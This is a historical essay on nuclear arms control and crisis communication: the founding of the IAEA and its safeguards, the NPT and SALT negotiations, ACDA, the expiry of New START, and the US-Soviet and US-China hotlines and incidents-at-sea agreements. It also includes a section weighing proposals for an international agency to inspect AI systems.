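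The wider membership joined the negotiations only in September 1956, when eighty-two states met in New York. Changing the draft statute required a two-thirds majority, and the twelve states behind it mostly defended it together. The sharpest dispute was over the IAEA's right to take custody of surplus plutonium. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries they helped, and the French and Swiss found a compromise. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that the conference approved the statute unanimously on 23 October and that 70 states signed it three days later. Communist China was absent because the United States had invited only members of the UN and its agencies, and it did not join the IAEA until 1984.

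States agreed easily partly because the statute required so little of them. Members had to pay a share of the costs, but they had to accept inspectors only if they received help through the agency or requested inspections. By Downs and colleagues' standard, this was a shallow agreement. Thailand, apparently prompted by the Americans, proposed a late addition that allowed a state to ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive, and the drafting committee did not bother to settle who would pay. The clause proved more important than delegates expected, because it later became a legal basis for inspections under the NPT.

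### How weak safeguards grew

IAEA safeguards are checks that nobody is turning civilian nuclear material or equipment to military use. When the agency opened in 1957 it had none, and in June 1958 six members of its board voted against even having a safeguards division. Later that year the United States agreed that Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, could inspect its own members. Washington cared more about tying West Germany into Western Europe than about the IAEA's authority. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

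The first general rules, adopted in 1961, were very cautious. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a normal visit, including their names and time of arrival. The host government could reject an inspector and choose the route inspectors took in and out. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway that generated almost no power. The agency's powers then grew in steps, which Fischer describes in detail.

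| Year | What the safeguards rules covered |
|---|---|
| 1959 | One Japanese research reactor, under special terms |
| 1961 | Reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat |
| 1964 | Reactors of any size |
| 1966 | Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, as well as reactors |
| 1968 | Plants that make fuel, as well as the above |
| 1971 | All peaceful nuclear material in NPT members without nuclear weapons |

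The turning point came in June 1963, when the Soviet representative astonished the IAEA's board by supporting stronger safeguards. Soviet relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had reason to regret helping China towards a bomb. But Fischer thinks the main reason was that the Soviet Union wanted international inspectors to watch West Germany's growing nuclear industry.

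American trade also helped, because the United States began to require IAEA safeguards whenever it signed or renewed an agreement to supply nuclear equipment, except with Euratom. Every customer but Japan objected strenuously at first, but they needed American supplies. By June 1970 the agency had agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors but only 10 power reactors.

### The quarrel over a NATO nuclear force

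States could still build weapons with material that these agreements did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty to stop this, and began private talks in 1962. The obstacle was the multilateral force, an American proposal for missile-carrying ships that NATO members, including West Germany, would own and crew together. The Soviet Union would not sign any treaty that allowed such a force.

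Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the non-proliferation treaty or the proposed NATO nuclear force mattered more. During 1964 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), under William Foster, pressed for a higher priority for the treaty and proposed a letter to reassure Moscow about the force. But a committee of senior officials decided arms control policy, and its chairman was Secretary of State Rusk, whose department was campaigning for the force. ACDA made little progress. Foster suggested promising that the force would not increase the number of independent powers able to use nuclear weapons, or simply that the United States would keep its veto over their use. The committee approved neither formula at the time, though both anticipated the eventual compromise. This account comes from ACDA's own history of the Johnson years, which naturally gives the agency the leading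 role.

Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who specialised in nonproliferation, gives similar credit to Foster and his deputy, Adrian Fisher. In *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), he writes that they argued persistently for the treaty until Rusk changed his position in mid-1966. Seaborg remarked that Rusk then went from being part of the problem to being part of the solution.

That summer in Geneva, Fisher showed the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a possible text "on a personal basis", so that neither government had to stand by it. It would have banned giving nuclear weapons to a state that had none, but did not mention groups of states, such as NATO. Fisher had been instructed to see how Roshchin reacted to the omission, but not to explain it. Roshchin called the text a step forward but said it could not serve as a basis for negotiation. On 30 August Foster told Rusk that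 no treaty was possible unless it also banned transfers through groups, and that a jointly owned NATO force was unrealistic.

The United States and the Soviet Union found room for agreement by leaving out the most awkward subject, consultations within NATO about nuclear planning. The Soviet foreign ministry decided that these consultations need not prevent a treaty if the text did not mention them. The United States could accept a ban on transferring nuclear weapons because it did not intend to give up control of its own. Confidential talks between the two governments began in New York in September 1966.

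The private channel helped because Fisher could test wording there without committing anyone or alarming West Germany. But he had little to offer until the State Department was willing to give up the multilateral nuclear force. ACDA understood what a treaty required two years before it had the authority to propose it.

### A treaty with a blank article

On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the ENDC in Geneva. President Johnson announced them the same day in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967). Article III, on safeguards, was blank. TIME's *Disarmament* reported that week that the negotiators had agreed to continue arguing about inspection later.

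The dispute was largely about who would inspect West Germany. Moscow wanted the IAEA to do it, while the Euratom states wanted to keep their own inspectors. Leaving the article on inspections blank let the co-chairmen present the rest of the draft before either side's allies could reopen it. The United States then spent the autumn negotiating mainly with its allies. The Soviets offered a compromise on 1 September, Germany, Italy and Japan objected, Euratom's members issued five principles in October, and Washington made a new proposal in November, according to the contents of an ACDA history released by the U.S. State Department (2018).

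The co-chairmen of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee presented a complete draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1968. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but let them negotiate the terms as a group, which accommodated Euratom. According to the committee's records, one delegate called this article the most important new element in the treaty. The new draft also included an obligation to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. Timerbaev believes that non-nuclear states would not have renounced nuclear weapons without it.

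The treaty could go to the General Assembly without the committee's unanimous agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, Roshchin had told Foster that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity, but that the co-chairmen could report the text and the state of the debate to the Assembly. The Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970.

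The treaty's safeguards article still left open what inspectors could do. An IAEA committee open to all the agency's members worked this out between June 1970 and March 1971. Euratom's negotiators then had instructions to let the IAEA make only spot checks on Euratom's own inspections. The two organisations eventually agreed that both would inspect, and Japan obtained nearly the same terms. West Germany and four other Euratom members ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan in 1976. Because the article had left the details open, the hardest technical bargaining took place in a standing body, where these states could settle the details before ratifying.

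The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes far stronger obligations than the IAEA's statute, but it is also more unequal. It requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, which exempts the United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments that wrote most of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had a secret weapons programme. The discovery led the IAEA to strengthen its routine inspections, which had concentrated on material at sites that governments declared.

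### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an international authority that would inspect AI systems more intelligent than people, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment (Quartz). OpenAI has since backed a US-led body with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In July 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

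The IAEA's history gives some support to the idea of a similar agency for AI. The IAEA began work while the superpowers were still building up their arsenals, so rivals do not need to trust each other before they create such a body. Its members had a reason to accept safeguards, because doing so gave them access to reactors and fuel. A permanent technical staff can also learn how to inspect before governments agree on everything that needs inspecting.

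Critics argue that states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers that summits and international scientific reports will help to build agreement. The IAEA's early years provide another answer, since states agreed to found the agency and left its powers to be decided later. Its members disagreed so strongly about safeguards that some did not want the agency to have a safeguards department.

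A stronger objection is that inspectors could not measure AI as they measure nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and compare the result with a plant's records, but someone can copy an AI model without anything going missing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of what makes nuclear safeguards work, and that a new agency modelled on the IAEA would lack the IAEA's source of knowledge. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that he thinks such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Inspectors could count the specialised chips used to train large models to find out how much computing power a company has, but they would also have to test the models to learn what the models can do.

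Enforcement would also be a problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish violations and can only report them to its members and the Security Council. An AI agency with the power to restrict deployment would therefore need more authority than the IAEA has ever had, and would face something like Baruch's difficulty with the veto.

Critics have also faulted Altman's plan for leaving out the United Nations, for example in NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. The IAEA's history only partly supports this objection. Its founders also started outside the UN, and eight governments probably wrote a coherent draft faster than eighty could have. But those eight governments let the Soviet Union, India and Brazil change the text before putting it to a conference. A US-led forum that invited China only to sign a finished text would repeat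 the 1955 plan, which the United States abandoned once the Soviet Union agreed to join.

The IAEA existed for fourteen years before it had rules for inspecting a country's whole nuclear industry. It got those rules only after the Soviet Union found its own reason to want inspections, American suppliers made inspections a condition of trade, and a separate treaty made them compulsory. An AI agency could likewise start with shared test methods and voluntary evaluations, but fourteen years is a very long time in AI. It would also have to inspect the United States and China, where the most capable models are, whereas the IAEA grew by inspecting other countries first.

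## The strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972: an official delegation and a secret White House channel

The United States and the Soviet Union promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate about their own nuclear weapons. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves.

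The United States negotiated through two channels at once. An official delegation met the Soviets in Helsinki and Vienna, while President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, dealt secretly with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. Both channels covered the same issues between the same governments, which makes it easier to see what each contributed.

### Who ran the talks

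Gerard Smith led the delegation. Nixon had also made him director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) early in March 1969, according to *A la Maison Blanche*, the French edition of Kissinger's memoirs (1979). Smith's team included a general, a former ambassador to Moscow and Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official. Their instructions came from an interagency committee, the Verification Panel, which met nearly fifty times during the talks. Kissinger chaired the panel, so he supervised the delegation's positions while running the secret channel that bypassed the delegation.

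Nixon told Dobrynin in February 1969 that he wanted a direct line to the Soviet leaders. Detailed bargaining on this line began in January 1971. Secretary of State William Rogers, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Smith did not learn of it until 19 May 1971, the day before Nixon announced its first result on television.

Nixon wanted secrecy partly because he disliked clearing positions with every department and blamed leaks on officials who wanted more concessions. He also wanted the credit. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, an essay based on the White House tapes, Garrity and Mahan found that he often mentioned the political capital Kennedy had gained from the 1963 test ban. He feared that Rogers and Smith would deny him the same advantage.

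### The understanding of May 1971

By late 1970 the formal talks had stalled over two issues. The Soviets wanted an agreement on missile defences alone, which would have left them free to keep building missiles. Their land-based force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967 and was instead fitting several warheads to each missile. Washington would limit its planned defences only if Moscow also limited its missiles. The Soviets replied that any limit on offensive weapons must include American aircraft based abroad and on carriers.

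On 9 January 1971 Kissinger proposed that the United States would accept a treaty on missile defences if the Soviets did not start building any more land-based missiles while the two sides negotiated a fuller limit. Dobrynin confirmed in February that the Soviet leadership agreed in principle, but a Communist Party congress delayed the details until late April.

The two channels then began to interfere with each other. At a dinner on 4 May the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, suggested to Smith that the two sides combine a treaty on defences with restraint on missiles. The following Sunday he explained the idea for five hours on a boat trip. Smith reported a new Soviet proposal, unaware that it closely resembled what Kissinger had already offered Dobrynin. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain that Nixon would take Semenov's proposal as a personal affront. According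 to the transcript published by the Office of the Historian, Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make such an offer. Kissinger had to arrange an official reply to Semenov without telling anyone in his own government why the proposal was awkward.

In the joint statement of 20 May, the two governments said they would concentrate that year on limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences and would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons "together with concluding an agreement to limit ABMs". Kissinger had asked for the word "simultaneously" in the accompanying Soviet letter. Dobrynin said that going back to the Politburo would cause delay, and Kissinger accepted Dobrynin's assurances instead.

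When Kissinger showed him the papers, Smith pointed out that the freeze seemed to cover only land-based missiles, leaving the Soviets free to build more missile submarines. In a note on the meeting he recorded "how loose the drafting was", and he told Kissinger he could take no responsibility for it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. When the delegations met again in July, the Americans wanted to negotiate both agreements in parallel, while the Soviets wanted to finish the one on defences first. The Soviets also argued that the understanding did not cover submarines. The agreements took nearly another year to finish.

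### What each channel settled

Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 and met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Their discussions and the work of the two delegations produced the texts that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May. The two countries also signed an agreement on preventing naval incidents that week.

| Issue | Who settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link between defences and missiles | Kissinger and Dobrynin, May 1971 | A treaty and a temporary freeze, concluded together |
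| Number of defence sites | Smith sounded out Semenov; Brezhnev made the offer to Kissinger in April 1972 | Two sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site |
| Submarine missiles | Brezhnev and Kissinger set the Soviet ceiling; the delegations and the summit settled the counting | 950 launchers for the Soviet Union, 710 for the United States |
| Definition of a heavy missile | Nobody | A statement by the United States alone |
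| Several warheads on one missile | Nobody | No limit |

The ABM Treaty restricted radars that could guide interceptors. Each government used its own satellites and other instruments, which the treaty called national technical means, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's instruments. The treaty had no expiry date, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

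The Interim Agreement was to last five years. By the American count, it froze land-based missiles at 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviets had a programme that would have added launchers during those years and the United States did not, so the higher Soviet limit was not necessarily a concession, but it was still hard to defend politically.

### Submarines and heavy missiles

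In April Brezhnev had proposed a ceiling of 950 missiles on about 62 modern submarines, which the Soviets would reach partly by scrapping older land-based missiles. Kissinger accepted the figures and left the details to the delegation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing written for Nixon shortly before the summit. But Brezhnev and Kissinger had not agreed how many submarines the Soviets already had. This mattered because the Soviets had to scrap old launchers only in exchange for new ones above that number. The Soviets counted 48 submarines. On 21 May Kissinger cabled Smith from Salzburg, on his way to Moscow, that the real figure was 41 to 43. The Soviet count would have allowed five to seven more submarines without scrapping anything.

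During the summit, Smith explained the delegation's alternative, which counted launchers, in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972). He began with intelligence estimates of 608 to 652 launchers on modern Soviet submarines, finished or under construction, and added 100 on older ones, for a total of 708 to 752. The Soviets also had 209 old land-based missiles they could scrap. Subtracting these from 950 gave 741, which Smith's team rounded to 740. He called this a "relatively safe arbitrary figure" because the Soviets would then have to scrap essentially all of the old missiles to reach 950. The final protocol used 740. The experts repaired the bargain in the last days before the signing ceremony, under pressure from both capitals. On 19 May, Kissinger (1972) had told Smith that the Soviets were complaining through the secret channel that his delegation was slow,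 and that Nixon wanted to finish by the 24th.

The trouble over heavy missiles had a different cause. Both sides agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets would not define the boundary between the two. The largest Soviet light missile, the SS-11, had a volume of about 67 cubic metres, and the heavy SS-9 about 220. The Americans proposed a limit of 70 cubic metres for light missiles. As the summit opened, Smith predicted that the Soviets would refuse, and they did. The United States then declared that it would regard any missile "significantly" larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The declaration did not bind the Soviets, who later replaced many SS-11s with the considerably larger SS-19. American critics called this cheating, though the agreement did not define a heavy missile.

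The back channel was probably not to blame for the missing definition, because the experts had already argued for one in Helsinki and failed, and their presence in Moscow would probably not have changed that. The deadline did more harm, because Nixon had little chance of getting the Soviets to reconsider once he had arranged to sign on a particular Friday. The negotiators also deliberately left out multiple warheads, which let both sides add warheads without adding missiles. Smith wanted to stop them early on, but the Pentagon did not want to give up its lead, and the Soviets did not want to be frozen in second place.

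### Was the back channel necessary?

In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, written for a collection of American and Soviet records of the secret White House channel, Kissinger argued that the channel did less than people supposed but achieved things no other venue could. He estimated that at least 90 percent of the SALT negotiations went through the official system. The channel was used when the two governments, or the American agencies, were deadlocked. He credited it with breakthroughs on the link between offensive and defensive weapons in May 1971 and on the counting of submarines a year later.

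The White House channel did have some advantages. Smith could not settle a quarrel between ACDA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and he could bargain only over missiles, while Kissinger could bring in other subjects. In May 1971, when the Soviets tried to take up missile defences first, Kissinger told Nixon that he had instructed the American ambassador in Bonn to drag out talks on Berlin, where Moscow wanted an agreement. The approach to China gave him further leverage. In March 1972 Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that he would study the American position on submarines while the Soviet delegation was still rejecting it, though the account of that letter comes from Kissinger's own staff.

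Smith thought the first breakthrough was smaller than Kissinger claimed. In his memoir *Doubletalk*, which Garrity and Mahan quote, he wrote that the Soviets had insisted on linking offence and defence from the beginning and only partly abandoned the link in late 1970. If so, Kissinger spent several months bringing them back to their earlier position. Semenov's suggestions to Smith in May 1971 indicate that the delegation might have reached a similar agreement, and Kissinger told Dobrynin that Smith believed he could conclude one along those lines. This evidence is inconclusive, since Semenov may have been using what Kissinger had already offered.

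Kissinger maintained that the lack of an agreed record of his conversations with Dobrynin caused no problems, and quoted Dobrynin as saying the same. The two men may well have understood each other. But Garrity and Mahan found that the formal talks bogged down after May 1971 because the two sides disagreed about what had been settled in the channel.

Breaking the deadlock probably did require someone who could speak for the president, but it is much less clear that it required keeping the delegation uninformed. In 1963 Harriman also had a president's confidence, and he took a seismologist and ACDA officials with him to Moscow. Kissinger went into some of the decisive sessions without technical advisers or even an American interpreter, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. Smith called it "a one man stand". Most of Nixon's reasons for excluding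 his own officials concerned leaks, rivalry and credit.

The secrecy also caused problems that appeared only later. Congress approved the agreements almost unanimously in 1972, but Senator Henry Jackson attached a demand that future agreements set equal limits. Nitze left the American team in protest and joined the critics, as did Admiral Thomas Moorer, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs during the talks. Krepon concluded in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that the duplicity brought no better terms and contributed to the backlash. The unequal numbers would have angered Jackson no matter who negotiated them or how. But some of the people best placed to defend the agreements had learned about them the night before they were announced on television, or from the announcement itself.

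By Kissinger's account, the secret channel worked less well once the departments knew about it. Before that, they moved towards positions they thought feasible, because nobody wanted the blame for failure. Afterwards, knowing that he would step in, they took their most extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. He called the arrangement a product of unique circumstances, "not a precedent for the future".

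The agreements were durable. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002. Both countries broadly kept to the Interim Agreement after it lapsed in 1977, until President Reagan ended the US policy of doing so in 1986. But the agreements required fairly little change from either side. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that both governments already doubted the value of missile defences before they limited them, and that some arms treaties mostly confirmed what the parties would have built anyway.

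### The Standing Consultative Commission

In their first session, in 1969, the delegations agreed that any agreement would need a permanent body to deal with problems that arose later. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. Each side sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. At a June 1974 meeting in Geneva, the American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sat with several serving and retired military officers, according to the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974).

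The commission met in private and published nothing unless both commissioners agreed. It could not punish anyone or rule on who was right. One government could ask about something its satellites had seen, and the other could explain it or quietly change it. After the Americans asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles in tests, the activity stopped. When the Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from their satellites, the Americans made the shelters smaller. The commission also wrote the procedures for dismantling old launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in every case the United States raised during the early years, the Soviets either stopped the activity or gave information that eased American concern. Confidentiality made it easier to settle these concerns because neither government had to retreat in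 public.

The commission did not resolve the dispute over the radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to stand on a country's edge and face outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide defence, but this one stood far inland. When the Americans raised it in the commission in 1983, the Soviets answered that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar a clear violation of little military importance, since it was unsuited to guiding interceptors. The Soviets had apparently chosen the site for convenience.

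By then the Reagan administration was publicly accusing Moscow of cheating and had announced a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the treaty. The Soviets, in turn, complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The commission could do little while both governments had more to gain from the argument than from ending it. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations, and returned to compliance.

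Later treaties on nuclear missiles created similar commissions. Podvig and Woolf found that the commissions solved technical problems well but resolved serious disputes only when both governments wanted to preserve the treaty.

### What happened to ACDA

When conservatives attacked the Interim Agreement, Nixon and Kissinger removed senior ACDA officials and replaced key negotiators. Smith left as well. Krepon described the removals as a way to deflect blame and appease the Pentagon. The agency had often opposed the concessions and loose wording for which its people were now blamed.

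ACDA became part of the State Department on 1 April 1999, under a law passed the year before. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had pressed for the merger. Supporters argued that the agency duplicated the State Department's work, and that arms control advice would carry more weight with a secretary of state behind it. Opponents answered that diplomats have to balance many interests with any foreign government and will sometimes put the others ahead of arms control.

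Opponents of the merger can cite some good examples. In the 1960s ACDA kept arguing for the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the State Department preferred a NATO nuclear force. Under President Clinton it restored the strict reading of the ABM Treaty, which his two predecessors had loosened, according to the National Security Archive. It also kept people like Graybeal on staff, who knew what negotiators had meant by a clause years earlier.

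SALT shows the limits of an agency's independence, though. ACDA was too small to match the Pentagon, and its director could be chief negotiator without knowing what his government had offered. Folding ACDA into the State Department would not have helped in 1971, because Nixon did not tell Secretary of State Rogers either. A president can always hand a negotiation to someone else; the Treasury, for example, leads the AI talks with China. A separate agency is more useful for preserving expertise and making sure somebody argues for an agreement before the president has decided whether he wants one.

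### The end of New START

The last treaty in the line that began with SALT was New START, signed in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal between them to do nothing drastic for six months.

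Russia had proposed keeping the treaty's limits after it expired, but the two governments did not do so. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has resisted because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" because they would need long, expert-level work (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

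The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

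## Hotlines and incident agreements between rival powers

Governments that cannot agree to limit their weapons may still agree on how to reach each other when something goes wrong. Such an arrangement costs little and removes no weapons, so it is usually easier to negotiate than an arms treaty. Getting the other side to answer can be much harder. Between 1963 and 2015, the United States set up four quite different channels with the Soviet Union and China for handling incidents.

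| Year | Channel | Who negotiated it | Who operates or operated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Washington-Moscow hotline | Delegates to the Geneva disarmament committee | A Pentagon command centre and a civilian office in Moscow |
| 1972 | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement | The two navies | Naval attachés and a yearly meeting of admirals |
| 1998 | US-China military maritime agreement | The two defence ministries | Defence officials at periodic meetings |
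| 2015 | US-China understanding on commercial cyber theft | Security and law-enforcement officials | A ministerial dialogue with its own hotline |

### The Washington-Moscow hotline

In 1962 both superpowers proposed faster communication between heads of government, but only as part of plans for general disarmament. The Cuban missile crisis that October, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, made the need more urgent. In December the United States gave the Geneva committee a list of measures against accidental war that governments could adopt one at a time, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The American and Soviet delegates signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The Geneva committee was making no progress on a test ban, but a hotline needed no inspectors and favoured neither side.

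The hotline carried only written messages. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with teleprinters to receive its messages. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government had to keep its end working continuously, name the agency responsible and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The main American terminal is in the Pentagon, where the Joint Staff runs and routinely tests the line, while civilians staffed the one in Moscow, according to Electrospaces (2012), a blog on government communications.

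The first substantive hotline message reached Washington just before 8 a.m. on 5 June 1967, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In it, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged President Johnson to use his influence on Israel to stop the fighting. Johnson replied about an hour later, according to notes published with Kosygin's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ* (1967). The Office of the Historian counts 20 messages between the two men in six days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

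The hotline let each leader explain a military movement to the other while it was happening, although nobody can show that the Soviets would otherwise have misread the flight. Ordinary diplomacy was working too, since Secretary of State Rusk had sent a message to his Soviet counterpart more than two hours before Kosygin's arrived. Both governments valued the hotline enough to modernise it under agreements in 1971, 1984 and 1988. A working group under the SALT delegations negotiated the 1971 agreement, which added satellite links.

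### Rules for two navies

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s with mock attacks, low passes and deliberate bumping. In 1967 ships of the two navies collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted American captains' orders to allow for the use of weapons. The Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was not hard to imagine what might happen if warships shot at each other when they collided (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*).

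The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The negotiators then needed only two rounds, according to FAS. Their agreement sets rules for captains and pilots. Ships must stay clear of the other side's formations and of ships that are launching aircraft. They may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridges, and aircraft may not perform aerobatics overhead. Each navy passes complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review them.

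Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years. These figures are second-hand, and Pedrozo does not explain how the incidents were counted. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The navies' behaviour during crises is better evidence. Almost 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War in 1973, and no serious incident occurred between them.

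A harder test came in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the Americans alleged eight violations of the Incidents at Sea agreement around one ship in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then accuse the Americans of breaching the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like the American ones. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

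In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes an American delegate as saying that the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it set the service apart by giving it a direct relationship with the US Navy. Soviet admirals therefore had their own reason to preserve the agreement when relations between the two countries were bad.

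The agreement did not stop either government from deliberately confronting the other. In 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. Griffiths notes that the captains could talk to each other throughout, which helped keep the damage small. Four months later the admirals discussed the episode frankly at their yearly meeting, and within another year the two governments settled their legal dispute over passage. The meetings continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. The U.S. Naval Institute notes gaps of several years, but American and Russian delegations were still meeting in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

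### Calls to Beijing

The United States did not want the same agreement with China. Its negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title of the 1998 agreement because of their Cold War associations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. They copied the yearly consultations from the Soviet agreement but left out the signals American and Soviet ships exchanged to show their intentions. Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon during the negotiations, later argued that a full incidents agreement would give China's navy the prestige of an equal. That objection is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. His stronger objection was that fisheries patrols and other civilian vessels did most of the harassing, and an agreement between navies would not bind them.

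The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, telephoned the foreign ministry that morning and got no answer. Officials did not meet him until almost 12 hours after the collision, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an interview with the State Department official Darryl Johnson.

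Much of the delay seems to have come from confusion. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned at a later seminar in Beijing that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five different reports. He recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that Chinese participants told him their government had not worked out what to do. According to Johnson, the foreign ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the defence ministry, and the talks almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America because the leadership had not delegated the matter.

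Blair had also tried to prevent the accident. A few weeks earlier he had approved a warning to the Chinese military, sent through the American defence attaché, that its pilots were flying dangerously close. He never found out whether the officers who received it passed it on. The 1998 agreement did not provide a way for the two pilots to talk or for the two headquarters to exchange urgent messages. The parties held a special meeting about the collision, but not until September.

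In 2008 the United States and China agreed on a defence hotline. To use it, one government requests a call between senior officials, and the other has at least 48 hours to reply. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, nobody answered the phone, according to a former Pentagon adviser quoted in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the system, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but when Americans called about anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

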